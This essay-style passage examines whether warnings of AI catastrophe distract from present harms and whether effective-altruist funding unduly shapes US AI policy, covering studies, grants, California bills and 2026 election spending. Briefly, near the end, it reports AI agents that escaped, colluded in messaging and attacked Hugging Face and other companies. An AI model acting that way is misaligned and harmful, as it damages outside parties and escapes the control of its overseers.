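Many AI ethicists doubt that work on present harms and work on extinction can usually grow side by side, because the public, researchers, donors and legislators have limited time and money, although a legal duty to report faults could help people who worry about either bias or extinction. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a demand that *Big bang, low bar* discusses in detail. This distraction argument, unlike the moral critique behind it, is a causal claim that present harms would get more attention, research, money or legal protection if people warned less about AI catastrophe.

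Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the distraction argument into steps. According to its supporters, warnings of catastrophe increase hype and investment, help technology executives dominate policy debates, let companies steer discussion towards the future, and lead politicians to write laws about systems that don't exist yet. For each step, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether the effect is real, whether the warnings cause it, and whether it hurts work on present problems. They find most of the steps unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, and much of their evidence is single examples. But they ask the right questions, and the answers may differ between the public, researchers, donors and governments, since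 a warning could sway a minister without changing public opinion.

### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose a convenient one after seeing the data. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI threatening humanity. Others read headlines about present harms such as discrimination, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

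Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter. The table shows how reading about existential threats changed ratings of present harms, compared with reading nothing.

| Rating of present harms | February 2024 (3,000 people, US) | May 2024 (3,000 people, US and UK) | June 2024 (4,800 people, US) |
|---|---|---|---|
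| AI's ability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines distracted people, these numbers should be negative, but only one is. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, only the +0.18 was statistically significant. The −0.42 narrowly missed significance, and it didn't recur in the larger experiment a month later. Averaging the two results for impact gives a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would be a small distraction even if it were real. The headlines did make people more worried about catastrophe, raising their rating of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they still thought present harms were more likely.

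This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias, but much weaker evidence about institutions. Participants could rate both kinds of risk highly without choosing between them, whereas a newspaper has one front page and a parliament has limited time. The experiments also can't show what years of warnings do, or how a donor or legislator would respond. The paper's title makes a stronger claim than Hoes does in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, which says that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human-like, agrees that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

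News coverage partly shows how editors use their limited space. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to classify the harms described in 12,385 online articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the American articles, 37% covered economic, social or environmental harm, 31% malicious use, 20% discrimination or toxic content, and 20% the safety and failures of AI systems. That last category includes ordinary malfunctions as well as loss of control.

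Catastrophe clearly did not dominate the news. But these totals cover the whole period, so they can't show whether discrimination got less attention after warnings of extinction multiplied in 2023. They also include complaints that AI ethicists might not share. Among American outlets, right-wing ones covered discrimination and toxic content in the largest share of their articles (36%), and some of those articles were about AI being biased against conservatives.

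### Two research fields that rarely meet

Displacement is easier to imagine in research, because a researcher who spends a year on deceptive AI can't spend the same year on biased hiring software. Two recent studies found that the two fields have little to do with each other, which some readers might see as support for the distraction argument.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics. Classified by keyword, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 mixed. Of the co-authorships they counted, 83.1% were between two people in the same field. If authors had chosen partners without regard to field, the figure would have been about 50%.

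The two fields are less separate than they appear from the 83.1% figure, because 51% of authors with at least two papers had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations stayed within their field. Those figures combine to 83.1% only if every researcher belongs to one field or the other, so the calculation must have left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side.

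Roytburg and Miller write in their summary that 5% of papers are responsible for over 85% of the links between the fields. Their detailed results give a similar figure for authors instead of papers, with the best-connected 5% of authors appearing on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect this network however the fields are labelled, so the concentration is little evidence of a split. There is stronger evidence in the distances between researchers, since only 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

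For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety. They had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas, and they checked 272 of the scores themselves. Their agreement with the model was only moderate at first, but it improved after they read the model's explanations and revised some of their own judgments.

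Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 95.4% of papers did not engage with the other field in any depth. Of the remaining 163, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers made up 26 of those 32. Open hostility is therefore rare in research papers, however common it is online. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scores can't show whether researchers ignored the other field on purpose or because it wasn't relevant to their work. Someone testing whether a hiring tool treats women fairly, for example, has no obvious reason to discuss rogue AI.

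Neither study shows that one field has grown at the other's expense. Rare co-authorship between two fields doesn't mean that one is holding the other back. A shrinking share of papers wouldn't prove displacement either. If ethics papers rose from 500 to 1,000 a year while safety papers rose from 100 to 1,000, ethics would fall from 83% of the total to 50% despite having doubled. The distraction argument requires that ethics would have grown more without the boom in safety, and nobody has estimated that.

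Some people probably have switched from AI ethics to AI safety. Ahmed and colleagues' study describes an imagined student who starts out worried about the ethics of technology and ends up in AI safety. If many real careers follow that path, AI ethics is losing recruits. A simple way to start finding out would be to ask safety researchers what they would otherwise have worked on.

### Money

Donors give AI safety far more than they used to, but nobody publishes comparable funding figures over time for AI ethics, so the two can't be compared properly. People in the field still notice a difference. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) quotes a governance researcher who said that "the safety groups have money and presence".

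The few grants that can be compared don't suggest that donors abandoned AI ethics when warnings of extinction became prominent. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, $1 million over three years in 2021. In August 2023, three months after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction, it gave another $1.1 million over two years. That raised its annual support from about $333,000 to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI and the public interest. This evidence covers only one grantee and a promise without a timetable, which is too little to establish a trend, but it counts against the idea that funding collapsed suddenly in 2023.

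Whether AI safety took money from AI ethics also depends on what the donors would have funded otherwise. If Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna stopped worrying about AI catastrophe, their money would more likely go to bednets, pandemics or farm animals than to audits of hiring software. The growth of AI safety may therefore have taken more money from global health than from AI ethics. Safety work could more plausibly displace ethics work inside a company or government agency, where one budget may have to cover both, but outsiders rarely see those budgets.

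Some safety funding also goes to people who want to connect the fields. Schmidt Sciences, one of the donors on Manifund's list, supported Kasirzadeh's work. Bo and colleagues write that one of their interviewees, who reviews grant applications, saw "promising movement" towards funding research on AI's social effects.

### What governments have done

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both bias and catastrophe, which suggests that warnings of catastrophe did not distract legislators from present harms. Companies that supply AI for high-risk uses such as hiring must check their training data for bias, and those that make the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks. The duties for high-risk uses were already in the European Commission's 2021 proposal, and lawmakers kept them when they added the rules for general-purpose models.

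The Commission gained powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, but an amendment passed that summer delayed the high-risk duties, which address present harms, until December 2027 and August 2028. This order is what we would expect if warnings of catastrophe distracted legislators from present harms. But the Commission justified the delay mainly by the lack of technical standards and the burden on business, neither of which concerns extinction. The amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images of people, so legislators had not lost interest in present harms.

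American states have paid much more attention to bias than to loss of control. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) finds that the number of state laws on AI rose from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024. It also examines reports by 18 state committees set up to advise on AI. Of these reports, 61% mentioned unfair discrimination and none mentioned AI pursuing its own goals against human interests, a risk mentioned in 48% of the research papers used for comparison. Only about one report in six mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm.

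These reports are advisory, so mentioning a harm may not lead to action. Vermont's committee recommended no new state regulations. But Migineishvili and colleagues' findings suggest that AI's benefits are more likely than extinction to draw legislators' attention from present harms. Eleven of the 18 committees wanted AI to help their state's economy, and the reports discussed benefits in more depth than risks.

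In 2024, California did the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. As Swoboda and colleagues point out, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination the same year. California passed a law on catastrophic risk in 2025, but it kept its protections against deepfakes.

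Federal policy has mostly helped or hurt both causes together. President Biden's 2023 executive order dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. The Trump administration later scrapped it as a barrier to innovation. The administration also proposed a ten-year halt to state regulation of AI, which would have threatened laws on present harms and on catastrophic risks, but Congress rejected the proposal.

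Britain provides better evidence for the critics. At the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four sessions on risks were mainly about catastrophic ones, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights and fairness. Time at a summit is limited, so sessions on one kind of risk leave less time for others. A House of Lords committee later warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers, just as climate summits prioritize warming over the loss of local habitats. That is a fair point about extinction, but bias also crosses borders. British police, for example, were using face-matching software from a German company.

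Then, in February 2025, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. This is close to a documented case of present harms losing attention, since a public body with scarce technical staff chose to concentrate on the most serious risks. But it doesn't show that those staff would have worked on bias if nobody had warned about catastrophe, because the institute existed as a result of those warnings.

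The police kept using a face search that officials knew was biased mainly because the biased version gave them more suspects, not because warnings of catastrophe had distracted the public. More public attention might still have forced a change sooner.

### Attempts to join the fields

Some researchers would rather combine AI safety and AI ethics than argue over which deserves more attention. Roytburg and Miller suggest tests that a model could pass only by both resisting attempts to override its safeguards and treating different groups fairly. They also want ethicists to audit models for bias with safety researchers' tools for looking inside them, and they want conferences where reviewers from both fields judge joint work.

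Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identify problems that neither field can solve well alone. Methods for reducing toxic speech, for example, can make a model treat marginalised groups worse. Releasing a model's weights makes misuse easier, but keeping them secret leaves power with a few companies. Researchers in both fields also doubt that common tests of AI systems measure what they are meant to measure. This may be the easiest problem to start with, since neither side has to accept the other's view of the future.

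So far, AI safety and AI ethics overlap mostly in discussions of values. About 30% of the 59 papers that try to connect the two fields deal with moral reasoning, compared with about 10% of papers that don't. None of the 59 deals with making models robust against attack, a subject that about 20% of the other papers cover. Of the 59, 13 of the 38 papers from AI safety discuss public oversight, including audits and incident reporting, but only one of the 21 from AI ethics does.

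The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds an annual conference for both communities. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly from the 2026 meeting. People from different disciplines largely agreed on how severe four risks were, from loss of skills to human extinction. Yet technical researchers worked with other disciplines least often, and one interviewee said the conference's attempts to bring people together "didn't quite work this year". People who attend such a conference are probably more open to cooperation than most, so the obstacles may be greater elsewhere.

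Many of those obstacles are practical. Studying how AI affects people takes time, participants and often ethical approval. After losing a grant, one interviewee had to drop an experiment that would have cost $300,000. Another put the cost of a purely computational paper at less than $1,000. Junior researchers also depend on supervisors who may not value the other field's methods. One doctoral student described adding social questions to a thesis while "making it still look like an AI research PhD".

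It may be worth keeping AI safety and AI ethics somewhat separate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that a forced merger could weaken independent lines of research, and that some disagreements are about values and won't disappear with better evidence. The risk would be greater for AI ethics if safety donors paid for most of the joint work. Donors could favour the questions that already interested them, and ethicists who depended on their grants would find it harder to say that those were the wrong questions.

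## The charge of undue influence on AI policy

Critics of effective altruism think that many people who advise the US government on AI depend too heavily on the movement's donors. Coefficient Giving, mostly under its old name, Open Philanthropy, has funded think tanks, advisers who work in Congress and a charity that helped write a California bill. The critics object that experts who seemed independent of one another had the same backer. Nobody has shown that the grants broke the law.

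### Think tanks and advisers

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies AI and national security. Its first director, Jason Matheny, later worked in President Biden's White House and then became head of the RAND Corporation, a think tank that has advised the American government since the 1940s. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) quotes Politico's reporting that Open Philanthropy gave RAND grants of $5.5 million and $10 million in 2023.

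RAND also helped draft the executive order on AI that Biden signed that October. A letter to RAND published by the Senate Commerce Committee cites Politico's finding that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts. They worked mainly on Section 4, which required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. The letter adds that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress. One AI researcher told Politico that RAND had gone beyond technical assistance and become an "influence operation", according to Liberty Nation, a conservative website. RAND's spokesperson replied that RAND exists to research important topics and share the results, as DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reports.

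The six recommendations are weak evidence of anything improper, because Congress holds hearings to get recommendations and the official made these in public. The private drafts matter more, since opponents couldn't respond to a text they hadn't seen. But nobody has shown that Open Philanthropy chose the wording, and the White House was free to reject it.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical knowledge in government and pays their salaries. It started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Bordelon's October 2023 Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, found more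 than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some were already involved in negotiations over AI rules.

At the time, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley were working on a plan to require companies to get a licence before developing advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies could cope with such a system and that it "concentrates existing monopolies". Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, answered that Horizon was a separate organisation. According to The New American, a right-wing magazine, he said Horizon's founders had worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy only until they could set up their own legal entity. He also denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows.

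Levine's reply deals with direct control, but fellows may also be influenced by knowing who pays for most of the jobs in AI safety. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity recommendation by Founders Pledge, another EA-linked group, reports that every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. That suggests Horizon picks people who want to serve, but it also means its influence lasts long after it stops paying them.

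Outside organizations have lent experts to the government for decades under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown academic who became Biden's AI adviser, defends the practice in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. He says he followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He adds that President Trump has used the same law to hire AI experts.

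Open Philanthropy also supported smaller think tanks. Semafor traced the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's funding to Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI governance. Open Philanthropy's website also lists a $423,500 grant to the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation for work on AI safety policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which critics often place in the same network, told Semafor that its co-founder was funding it entirely himself.

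Critics make a similar complaint about the press. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reports that AI safety donors paid for journalism. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* points to *The Argument*, a centre-left outlet that received $1 million from Open Philanthropy and later ran a favourable review of a book predicting that AI would destroy humanity. The grant's stated purpose was to fund journalism about economic growth and abundance. One favourable review doesn't show that the donor bought coverage, but readers would reasonably want to know about the grant.

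### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The final bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut the models down. It would also have let the state sue if a model caused a catastrophe.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the charity behind the 2023 statement on extinction, had by then received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy. It set up a separate lobbying group after Wiener and other politicians asked for help, and the group became an official co-sponsor of the bill. From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the bill, claims that CAIS and its director, Dan Hendrycks, "drafted the bill in all but name".

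Even if that is right, it is less unusual than it sounds, because in California a bill's "sponsor" is an outside group that proposes or promotes it, and unions and trade associations often sponsor bills. The more telling complaint in From the New World is that when ChatGPT made politicians anxious to act, almost all the groups working on AI policy came from the effective altruist community. Legislators turned to them because "they were the only ones who showed up". The US Senate then invited more than 150 people with varied opinions to a series of forums, but nothing similar happened in Sacramento.

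Once SB 1047 was introduced, the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun publicly opposed it, as did OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models according to their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

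Newsom then sought advice from a group of experts that Li helped lead. Their work shaped SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which Alex Bores co-wrote in the state assembly. Effective altruists got part of what they wanted in California, but only after a public defeat, and Li, one of their best-known opponents, helped set the terms.

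### Money in the 2026 elections

By 2026 both sides were spending heavily on elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on advertising if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First formed a few months later to oppose it. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded its parent organisation, Public First Action.

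Public First has links to effective altruism but is not an effective altruist organisation. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Public First's named donors include two Anthropic researchers and other people connected to effective altruism and AI safety. The table compares the two networks, using Stan's figures, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) and the election tracker at Citation Needed.

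| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic |
| Total raised | Over $140m by April 2026 | Over $80m by June 2026 |
| Election spending by July 2026 | $24.7m | $20.8m |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8.1m against him | About $15m for him |

Industry had raised much more than the other network, but by July it had spent only slightly more. It spent far less than the other network on Bores, who was running for Congress in New York. Sledge (2026) calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that his race accounted for $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

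After that, both networks became cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to closely contested races in the general election. Leading the Future's biggest bet was $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that most of the money the AI and cryptocurrency industries spent on competitive races went to losing candidates. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

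Public First did worse on openness than on results. Super PACs must name their donors, but Public First Action is a type of non-profit that doesn't have to. Transformer found that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to its super PACs. The money couldn't have come from Anthropic, which barred the use of its $20 million gift to influence federal elections. That ban restricts Public First less than it seems to, because Anthropic's money can pay for other work, which leaves unrestricted gifts available for elections.

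Public First Action also gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, which spent the same amount on ads supporting Manny Rutinel in a Colorado primary and attacking his rival. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* reports that neither group disclosed the payment before Rutinel won. The online ads covered subjects like immigration and drug prices and did not appear to focus on his views on AI. Public First's spokesperson confirmed the payment and said Latino Victory Fund had decided which ads to run. Rutinel had sponsored Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state repealed and replaced after pressure from industry and the Trump administration.

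Leading the Future named its super PAC's donors but was less open about where the money went. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, filed a complaint accusing two Leading the Future committees of sending over 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*). *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises Sledge's investigation, puts the total above $30 million.

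Defenders of effective altruism are right that other rich people also spend money to influence AI policy. According to NOTUS, the two Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz gave $50 million of the $50.3 million that Leading the Future reported receiving in its filing for late 2025. The Nation (2026) reports that Innovation Council Action, a group aligned with the Trump White House, promised to spend $100 million on the midterms. According to the Brennan Center, Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and another company he co-founded gave $5 million to a pro-Trump super PAC.

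But election money is only a partial answer to the critics, who complain mostly about research and advice. Coefficient alone expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety this year, while AI super PACs spent $79 million on congressional races in the entire election cycle. Most of Coefficient's money goes to research and training, and AI companies fund their own large research and policy teams. Nobody publishes totals that would allow a fair comparison of what each side spends to shape policy.

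### Why a shared funder matters

Suppose a senator has no idea whether a proposed rule is needed, and that any one think tank gets such questions right 70% of the time. If five think tanks study the rule independently and all support it, the odds that they are right are:

(0.7 ÷ 0.3)^5 ≈ 69 to 1

If four of the five are repeating the fifth, the odds are only 7 to 3. A senator who assumes that all five reached their views independently will be far too confident, even if everyone involved is honest.

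Think tanks that share a funder are only partly independent of one another. Their researchers can do their own work, but the funder chose them, and many trained in the same programmes and read the same forums. Suppose a Horizon fellow reads a CSET paper, checks it with a contact at RAND and then advises a senator to support a bill that CAIS is promoting. The senator has heard from four organisations, all of which Open Philanthropy has supported. This is the critics' best argument, and it doesn't depend on a conspiracy or on any of the four being wrong.

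Industry can have the same problem, since a company's economists, lobbyists and favoured professors may also repeat one another. But philanthropists' interest in the result is harder for a senator to see than an AI company's, so the advice they fund may get less scrutiny.

### Would the rules protect big companies?

Critics also accuse the movement of aiding regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. If complying with a law costs $2 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.02% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $10 million spends 20%. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of promoting regulation to gain this advantage, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*.

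The argument is strong against licensing because, as Raji pointed out, a start-up without a licence can't compete at all. It is weaker against the bills that effective altruists helped to pass or nearly pass. A small start-up would pay little or nothing under them, because SB 1047 exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train, and SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

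The large companies didn't act as if SB 1047 would protect them either. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI's president later became one of the biggest donors to the campaign against state regulation. Anthropic is the main exception, and its support could reflect self-interest, conviction or both.

SB 1047's opponents worried more specifically that its duty to be able to shut models down could favour companies that keep their models' weights secret over those that publish them. A developer can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Wiener accepted the point and limited the duty to copies that the developer controls.

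### Would they help China?

Sacks (Fortune, 2026) and other officials also say that the movement's pessimistic warnings about AI could make America lose its lead over China. This is a serious objection to a halt that applied only to American companies, since Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. It is much weaker against SB 53, because publishing a safety plan takes very little time compared with training a model.

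Effective altruists have also supported restrictions that slow China down. According to the Washington Examiner, they and national security hawks tend to favour export controls on advanced chips, which make it harder for Chinese companies to train large models. The Trump administration, by contrast, decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China. Someone whose main concern was staying ahead of China would have reason to prefer the effective altruists' chip policy, whatever they thought of the movement's safety policy.

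### The Trump administration's campaign

In November 2025, Sacks claimed that Americans distrusted AI because of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded with a billion dollars. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Eva Roytburg, 2025) traces the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. Weiss-Blatt estimates that Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin together gave more than $1 billion, most of it through Open Philanthropy.

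The total is believable, since Coefficient's own figures for its AI grants up to 2025 add up to almost $850 million. Sacks called this "propaganda money", but Weiss-Blatt's figure covers efforts to study the risk as well as to reduce it, and much of the money paid for technical research and training. Her map includes university laboratories and blogs that may share ideas without coordinating. Bankman-Fried's foundation had also collapsed three years before Sacks named him as one of the network's backers.

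The administration took up the theme again in September 2026, after several AI leaders called for slower development. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax" and that the Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, posted its slogan against effective altruism. Scribner also reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, reports that officials were deliberately casting effective altruists as the enemy.

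The following week, a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump circulated in the White House. According to *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), the adviser wrote that the movement puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and hypothetical future people over the living. The adviser also accused effective altruists of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and counted Anthropic's Dario Amodei among the people who built their network. Amodei rejects that description of himself.

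The accusation about a pipeline is partly true, because the movement deliberately created courses, fellowships and jobs for people worried about AI. The claim about foreigners distorts a real principle. Effective altruists try to give a stranger abroad the same weight as a neighbour, not more, though many voters may dislike even that. The claim about shrimp has the least support. Some people in the movement work on shrimp welfare, but most members don't treat any kind of animal welfare as a top priority.

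Singer replied that effective altruists had directed $1.4 billion to charities that GiveWell expects to save more than 340,000 lives, and contrasted this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. This defends the movement's character well, but it doesn't answer the charge about AI policy, because a donor who saves many lives in Africa can still have too much influence in Washington.

The campaign's bigger weakness is that the warnings also came from well outside the movement. Curi and Caputo note that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, had all called for slowing AI down after agents hacked outside companies. They also quote a Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company and calls effective altruists' beliefs "crazy", so hostility to the movement isn't confined to one party. Support for rules also comes from both parties. Blumenthal is a Democrat and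 Hawley a Republican, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill.

By late September the White House's dismissal of AI safety was unusual even internationally. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. In November Trump softened his tone a little, but his policy changed much less. He said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

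### The Stanford Review's investigation

The most detailed version of the charge came from a conservative student newspaper at Stanford. Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026) claims that effective altruists made a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown, and that they exploited the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced AI bills. On 28 July, about 1,300 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for slower development of automated AI research.

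Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter, and Wang documents links between them and effective altruism. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an EA Forum account since 2015, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016, and worked for Longview Philanthropy, one of the field's larger funders. Encode has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

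Several of Wang's other claims are weaker:

- Wang writes that more than 1,200 agents colluded to escape and break into other systems. That is roughly how many exchanged messages, according to METR, but far fewer attacked Hugging Face.
- Wang ties Hedley to Bankman-Fried because the FTX Future Fund gave Longview $17.9 million. But the fund collapsed in 2022, and Hedley worked at Longview from 2024 to 2025.
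- Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, once worked at an institute founded by Jason Crawford, whom Wang calls an effective altruist. Crawford is better known for leading the "progress studies" movement, which wants technology to advance faster.
- Wang says both congressmen took donations from Anthropic. Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates, so the money must have come from Anthropic's employees or a committee they fund.
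- Wang describes Public First as "primarily funded by Anthropic", and Citation Needed's tracker makes a similar claim. Public First Action says it had raised more than $80 million by June, which would put Anthropic's $20 million at no more than a quarter. Nobody outside the group can confirm its total, and its secrecy about donors makes Wang's mistake easy to make.

Wang's account of Guidelight also leaves out a simpler explanation. Hedley and Adler had both worked at OpenAI, so they had colleagues in the industry and their own reasons to care about its safety practices. Lieu had been proposing AI legislation since 2023.

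The people Wang names were probably ready to act when something went wrong, and some of them knew one another. Campaigners for gun control or border security also prepare bills and letters in advance and release them when the public is paying attention. OpenAI disclosed the attack, and its own agents carried it out. It would have been a scandal if effective altruists had invented or caused it.

### Do the groups agree with one another?

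Most of the network's members believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and many support chip controls and public safety plans. But they disagree about what should come next, which is evidence against the charge that one donor controls them. MIRI and MacAskill, for example, are on opposite sides over an immediate halt. Open Philanthropy also told Roytburg that AI had "enormous potential" to speed up science and economic growth, which would be an odd thing to say if it were at the centre of a campaign against the technology.

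They also criticise one another in public. Transformer exposed Public First's hidden spending, even though its owner, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, takes money from AI safety donors. One Transformer reader complained that Public First was backing Republicans with no real commitment to AI safety and alienating possible allies on the left.

Some of this disagreement may be about tactics. From the New World quotes MIRI as saying that many people at other organisations agree with it but "say the watered-down version of the message" in public. If so, supporters of moderate proposals could see them as steps towards a halt without saying so. But MIRI has an interest in claiming secret allies, and MacAskill has given detailed reasons for opposing an immediate halt.

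The undecided senator should therefore count five EA-funded groups as little more than one when they say that the danger is serious. Their views on a particular bill deserve more weight as separate opinions, since sharing a funder hasn't made them agree on remedies.

### Where advocacy becomes undue influence

Every lobby pays people to make its case. Influence becomes undue when officials or voters can't find out who is paying, when an adviser serves a funder instead of the public, or when opponents can't get their case heard.

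The think-tank grants were made fairly openly. Open Philanthropy published many of them, and reporters could follow the money, although Coefficient's public database now omits some of its largest grants. The election spending was poorly disclosed. Colorado's voters had no way of knowing that an AI group had put $2 million into a primary. Public First chose to conceal this and could easily have avoided doing so.

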